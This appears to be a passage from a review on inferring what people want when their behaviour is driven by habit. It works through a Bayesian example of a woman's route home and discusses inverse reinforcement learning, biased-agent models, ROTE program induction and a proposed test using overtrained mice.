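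The argument holds only if the habit is still good for the person. If the bus company fixes the draft, the man's conclusion about the front seats becomes false, and he may avoid them on other buses too.

The same thing could happen to the woman whose bakery has closed. Suppose she decides that she must like the longer street, and then moves to a new office that puts the street six minutes out of her way. She no longer passes the corner, so her habit wouldn't take her there, but her new belief might. Rationalizing a habit that no longer serves its purpose can therefore do more harm than the habit itself.

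Her conclusion could also become true. If deciding that she likes the street leads her to enjoy its trees, as people came to prefer Greece, the extra six minutes may be worth it to her. An observer who had inferred this liking weeks earlier would still have been wrong at the time. A belief that the street still has fresh bread would remain false however much she came to like the street.

Cushman claims only that rationalization helps on average. Whether it does depends on how many habits still serve their purpose. Suppose treating a habit as a choice saves a person one minute a day if the habit still serves its purpose and wastes four minutes a day if it doesn't. Rationalization then saves her time overall only if more than four-fifths of the habits she rationalizes are still useful.

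That proportion could be lower than for habits in general. The woman had no need to wonder about her route while she was coming home with bread. She is more likely to look for a reason once a friend points out that the bakery has closed. If people mostly rationalize habits that no longer make sense to them, they will do it most often where Cushman's argument is weakest. He could reply that plenty of useful habits are puzzling too, like the man's choice of seat, but nobody has counted how many are.

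*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that any benefit of rationalization depends on the domain, and that Cushman goes too far in concluding that rationalization is mostly right because it must have evolved for a purpose. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) objects that rationalization typically adds errors to the picture of the world that people need for planning. This objection fits the woman at her new office well, but it is less convincing for the man on the bus, whose picture of the world improved.

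Thomas and Sarnecka accept that rationalization can lead to better decisions but think it sometimes does so by making beliefs less accurate. If they are right, a person's explanation of her habit could be good for her and still mislead anyone who relies on it to learn what she gets from the habit. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how strong the evidence for rationalization is.

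Cushman's argument is strongest when the person has forgotten or never knew why a habit formed, and nothing relevant has changed since. The woman meets neither condition, since she remembers the bread and has read the notice. All she could usefully infer from the walk is that the street used to be worth taking, which she already knows.

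## Methods of inference that allow for habit

The observer who became almost certain that the woman likes the longer street had left habit out of his model. If he includes it, he learns much less about what she likes from the same five walks.

### The bakery calculation with habit included

As before, the shorter street takes 10 minutes, the longer one takes 14, and β is 0.5 per minute. The observer still thinks there is a 0.10 probability that she likes the longer street enough to make up for eight minutes of walking. He now also thinks there is a 0.30 probability that she acts from a habit, which takes her down the longer street on 95% of evenings whether or not she likes it.

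That makes four possibilities. Before he sees any walks, he thinks there is a 63% chance that she compares the streets each evening and only wants to get home, and a 7% chance that she compares them and likes the longer one. He gives 27% to a habit without a liking and 3% to a habit with one. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Long walks in a row | Liking, if the model has no habit | Liking, if the model has habit | Habit |
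|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The first few walks mostly rule out the possibility that the woman compares the streets and only wants to get home, because she would then rarely take the longer one. The observer must then decide whether she takes it out of habit or because she likes it. Habit would take her down the longer street on 95% of walks and liking on 88%, so a long unbroken run of these walks favors habit. Since the habit works the same way whether or not she likes the street, his probability that she likes it returns to about 0.10, where it started.

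He can learn more by seeing her start from somewhere else. Suppose a meeting takes her to an unfamiliar part of town. From there she can get home in 10 minutes, or in 14 along the same longer street, and she doesn't pass the corner that triggers her habit. If she takes the shorter route, the probability that she likes the longer street falls from 0.22 to about 0.04. If she takes the longer one, it rises to about 0.68. In either case, he learns more than he would from another 45 evenings at the old corner.

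These figures depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. If he starts with a 0.05 chance of habit instead of 0.30, five walks raise the probability of a liking to 0.61. The assumed strength of the liking also matters. A woman whose liking was worth 16 minutes would almost never take the shorter street, so an unbroken run would favor that liking over a 95% habit. If he considers a liking of that strength instead, its probability after 50 walks is about 0.76.

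He also assumes that habit is as common among people who like the street as among people who don't. If 60% of those who like it have the habit, compared with 27% of the rest, the probability that the walker likes the street is about 0.20 after 50 walks.

The new starting point helps only if her liking for a route carries over to it and her habit doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer can't learn this from her behavior alone, so he has to assume it, but the evidence that habits weaken in new surroundings makes the assumption reasonable. She also has to know both ways home. If nobody has told her about the short way, she will go the long way because it is the only one she knows, and he will wrongly conclude that she probably likes it. And if she usually goes the long way because she enjoys seeing a neighbor at the old corner at half past five, she may take the short way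 home from the meeting, and he will mistake her liking for a habit.

### Naming the bias in advance

The corrected calculation includes one way people depart from planning and estimates it together with their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did this for two other departures, false belief and time inconsistency, but they didn't model habit.

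A time-inconsistent person makes plans and later abandons them. In one model, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly she discounts the future. If k is 1 and each step is a day, she would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

In one example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The model infers from her path that she preferred the café when she set out and gave in to temptation on the way. Another woman foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

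The model calculates how probable the observed path would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error. Evans and colleagues compared its conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 50 people watched someone choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for donuts and treat the café visit as random error. However, the paper reports a margin of error of seven points, so the 54% is consistent with an even split.

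The results were clearer when the researchers asked for explanations of the path. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the person knew the area and saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In another experiment, participants knew nothing about the person's beliefs or past choices, and they more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference. The model also favored these explanations, because temptation explains the path only if the person prefers the café to the donuts by the right amount.

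Habit is at a similar disadvantage if the observer considers how many habits someone might have. Suppose he splits his 0.30 for habit equally between a habit of taking the longer street and a habit of taking the shorter one. The habit of taking the longer street then has a probability of only 0.15, and five walks raise the probability of a liking to 0.32 instead of 0.22.

The main weakness of this approach is that it can account for only the biases someone has built into it. Given the walk home, the model by Evans and colleagues might infer that the woman wrongly believes there are roadworks on the shorter street, or that she is avoiding a cake shop there. Their programming method makes it easy to add other kinds of imperfect planning, so including habit wouldn't require a different approach.

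Testing such a model would be harder. Evans and colleagues judged theirs by whether it agreed with people, but Mazar and Wood found that people overlook habits in themselves and others, so a model that correctly recognized a habit could score worse than one that made the usual human mistake. Evans and colleagues themselves called for alternatives to human judgment as a test.

### Learning the bias from known wants

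Engineers could also try to learn how people depart from planning, without specifying the bias in advance. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference*, training a neural network on cases where they knew both the reward and the behavior so that it could learn how reward leads to behavior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, report that this improved very little on assuming random mistakes. Shah and colleagues attributed the small gain to the network, which was less reliable than exact planning.

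*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a program on tasks with known rewards so that it can infer what someone wants directly from her behavior, without a separate model of how she chooses.

Known rewards would get around the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, because the program would no longer have to infer from behavior both what someone wants and how they choose. But someone has to supply those rewards. An experimenter can do this for a rat by devaluing its food. For everyday habits, the obvious method is to ask people, but their answers may be wrong. If students say they drink coffee because they are tired, when the real cause is the café on their way to class, the program will learn to infer tiredness from coffee drinking.

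The program also needs a record of past behavior. Suppose two women at the corner both want only to get home. One has walked the longer street for months and takes it 95% of the time, while the other started work on Monday and takes it 12% of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of women like each of them but no record of their past walks, the program will estimate that such women take the longer street about 53% of the time, which is wrong for both.

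### What the wrong bias costs

Chan and colleagues measured how much it matters if an observer assumes the wrong bias. They used simulated people, because checking an inference about real people would require knowing what they want. They started from the standard equation for planning, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and altered one part at a time. The resulting biases included shortsightedness, optimism, loss aversion and overconfidence about controlling chance events, but not habit.

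In one set of tests, the observer had to infer which of 64 reward functions a simulated person had in each of 20 small random environments. The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes are penalized most. When the observer treated a biased person as a planner who makes random mistakes, it could score worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior.

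The same happens at the corner. Suppose the woman doesn't like the longer street. An observer who keeps his prior gives this a probability of 0.90, for a log loss of 0.11. After five walks, an observer whose model omits habit has a log loss of 7.8, and one whose model includes it has a log loss of 0.25. Including habit prevents nearly all of this increase in loss, although the second observer would still have done slightly better in this case by keeping his prior. Watching would help on average over many people for whom his assumptions hold.

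Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias often inferred goals much better, even when he was wrong about its strength. This is encouraging, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model of behavior will be entirely accurate.

But a mistake about the strength of a habit can become serious as observations accumulate. Suppose the observer thinks the habit takes her down the longer street 80% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. After five walks, he gives a liking a probability of 0.35, which isn't much worse than before. After 50 walks in a row down that street, he gives it 0.97, because a liking now explains the unbroken run better than an 80% habit does. He would do better to estimate the strength of the habit from the walks than to fix it in advance.

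Chan and colleagues found that biased people can be easier to understand than rational ones if the observer knows their bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a farsighted driver merged into a gap between two cars whatever his reward was. A shortsighted driver left the road to overtake if he cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. The observer's log loss was 1.38 for the farsighted driver, about the same as guessing at random among the four rewards, and 0.69 for the most shortsighted one.

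Habit doesn't offer this advantage. The shortsighted driver's actions reveal his wants because, as with every bias in the study, his wants still affect what he does. If a habit is completely rigid, the woman turns left whatever she wants tonight, so an observer can't infer her present wants from the turn, even with a perfect model of the habit. The model can only help the observer avoid reading too much into the turn.

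### Using the person's history

An observer who has watched a habit form knows more than one who sees it only after it has formed. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring rewards from an agent that is still learning. Their method assumes that the agent improves over time, so changes in its behavior are evidence of what it is trying to get.

If the observer had seen the woman gradually switch to the longer street while the bakery was open, he could infer that she had found something worth having there. He could also learn from what happened after the bakery closed.

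Suppose she acts on a cached value. The longer street's advantage starts at four minutes, since the bread was worth eight minutes to her and the detour adds four. Each walk without bread moves the advantage a tenth of the way toward its new value of minus four. The probability that she takes the longer street starts at 0.88, falls to 0.59 after five such walks, and reaches 0.35 after ten. For a planner who had read the notice, it would drop to 0.12 at once. The slow decline is good evidence that she used to get something from the street and no longer does.

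This works less well if habits store no values. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) assumes that they don't, in which case the woman's walks show no decline after the bakery closes. An observer using a method that assumes she will improve could easily conclude that she has finished learning and found the street she likes best.

*Predictive representations* (2024) discusses another kind of learner, which uses a successor representation. It remembers which situations an action usually leads to and judges them by what it wants now. If the woman learned this way and went off bread, she would stop taking the longer street immediately. But if the bakery closed while she still wanted bread, her stored prediction would be out of date, and she might keep taking the longer street until experience corrected it. Ordinary outcome devaluation changes only what the outcome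 is worth, so it can't distinguish this learner from a planner. An observer who relied on that test would class her as goal-directed, then wrongly infer from her walks past the closed bakery that she liked the longer street.

SWIRL (2025), a method for studying animal behavior, lets the reward depend on history. It divides a long recording into phases with different reward functions, and allows earlier choices and surroundings to influence later behavior. It described the animals' behavior better than versions that ignored history.

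How a model accounts for the effect of past actions matters to anyone using it to help a person. Suppose the woman takes the longer street more often because she took it yesterday. One model could give her a reward for repeating yesterday's walk, while another could treat repetition as a tendency unrelated to what she wants. Both could predict the same walks, but an app using the first would keep sending her the long way, while an app using the second would send her home by the shorter street. Economists face the same choice when they include the last purchase in their models.

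In their 2026 review of dynamic choice models, Rawat and Rust show that a perfect fit can mean little. An analyst can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the woman, that gives −0.05 for the longer street and −3.0 for the shorter one. Someone choosing by the usual exponential rule with these rewards takes the longer street 95% of the time, as she does. But these rewards only restate her behavior, and predictions based on them about what she does elsewhere could be badly wrong.

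One remedy in the review is to watch the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two places, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. Their proof applies to someone who plans in both. Suppose a woman takes the longer street 95% of the time at the old corner, but goes the short way 88% of the time from unfamiliar places. An observer who assumes that she plans everywhere would infer a liking for the longer street worth 9.9 minutes from the first behavior and no liking from the second. He would have to settle on a value in between or suppose that her liking depends on where she starts. If his model includes habit, this contradiction is his best evidence for it.

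The review also covers a model by Hoiles and colleagues in which attention takes effort, and which infers both what people want and how much effort attention takes them. This could describe a commuter who never checks for a faster route. But the model assumes that people decide sensibly how much attention to give, and someone acting from habit may not have decided anything. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose ability to plan is limited.

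### Inferring a routine instead of a goal

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on Ullman and Bass's finding that people often see others as following a script. It presents ROTE, a system that predicts what someone will do without first inferring what that person wants.

ROTE gives a language model a record of someone's actions and prompts it to write short computer programs that would produce the same behavior. For the woman, one program might be "at this corner, turn left". In the main experiments, ROTE generated 30 programs and weighted them by Bayes' rule. A program starts with more weight if the language model assigned it a higher probability, and gains weight when it correctly predicts the observed actions. Each program gives a single action for each situation, but ROTE allows for occasional exceptions, so one surprising step doesn't rule a program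 out. ROTE then combines the programs' predictions.

The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world where characters walk around walls and carry colored blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the border clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and asked ten people to act out the same behaviors. They also used a household simulator, where ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an AI agent would use next.

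The table gives each method's best accuracy across the language models and settings tested. The last column gives the accuracy that guessing would achieve if every action were equally likely.

| Behavior | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People acting out scripts, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
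| AI agents doing housework, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE clearly beat the alternatives, including a network trained to imitate behavior directly. But its predictions of people's actions several steps ahead were still wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The comparison is weaker evidence about inverse planning than it seems, because a better implementation of AutoToM, the system that infers beliefs and goals, might score much higher. AutoToM did no better than guessing on two of the three tasks. With two of the three language models it scored zero on everything, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

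Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the same behavior, and report that ROTE matched them. They found no significant difference for the scripted characters, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence of equal ability. People were better at predicting tasks with an obvious goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE was better at some repetitive tasks, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. The language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and the researchers think more capable ones may be needed to close the gap on the harder tasks.

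None of this tested habit. People acted out the scripts because the researchers asked them to, and they presumably meant to move up or patrol the border. They hadn't practiced for months, and nobody checked whether they would continue once they no longer had a reason to.

Even if we could predict a person's habit perfectly, we wouldn't know what the person wants. The rule "At this corner, turn left" describes the woman who turns from habit, but it would also describe her if she turned because she loved the trees or wrongly believed there were roadworks. ROTE could predict her turn equally well in all three cases, but a friend still wouldn't know from the prediction whether to stop her.

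Jha and colleagues say that their work is only about predicting actions. They add that if a belief is a disposition to act in a certain way, inferring someone's program amounts to inferring her beliefs. Even if that view of belief is right, it doesn't help us infer what she wants, because a woman disposed by habit to turn left may still wish she had gone the other way.

One proposed use of ROTE is to help robots that care for people anticipate their daily routines. This would be useful for a man who makes tea at seven every morning and wants it. But if he is trying to give up his evening cigarette, a robot that predicts the cigarette and brings him the lighter would make quitting harder.

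Programs like these could still help an observer find out what someone wants. "At this corner, turn left" and "go home by the street with the trees" predict the same walks from the old office but different walks from elsewhere. In one test, ROTE was given 20 steps of a character's behavior and used the same programs to predict what the character would do in a new environment. It was less accurate than in the original environment but still more accurate than the alternatives. An observer could watch the person in places where the leading programs make different predictions.

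The researchers also found that a strict script isn't always the best description. Requiring one did little harm to predictions when the characters followed scripts, but made them worse for agents doing housework. The researchers think inverse planning may be more suitable there, and they propose that future systems choose how much structure to use for each task. Such a system, if it worked well, could identify when to predict a person's actions from a routine, but it would still need other evidence to tell whether the person wanted the result.

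### A test on agents with known habits

Researchers have tested these methods on simulated biases, human judgments, recordings of animals, and people acting out scripts. A brief literature search found no test on people or animals already shown to be insensitive to the value of an outcome, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

Data from existing experiments could be used to test these methods. A researcher could give a method the training records and test lever presses of the mice studied by Manusky and colleagues, then use it to infer whether each mouse still wanted the drink that the lever delivered. The experimenters know the answer because they know which flavor each mouse had just drunk its fill of.

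A good method should usually infer correctly whether a mouse with two days of training wants the drink, since those mice still responded to devaluation. The presses of mice with seven days of training reveal almost nothing about what they wanted, so a good method should give each answer a probability near one half. At exactly one half, its log loss is 0.69. A method that gives a 99% probability that each pressing mouse wants the drink will be right half the time and have an average log loss of about 2.3.

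A method could infer goals better by using more than lever pressing. In the two-lever experiment, devaluation still reduced licking in the overtrained mice. If a method could learn from such records to give licking more weight than pressing, it would have evidence of what a mouse wants even when the pressing is habitual.
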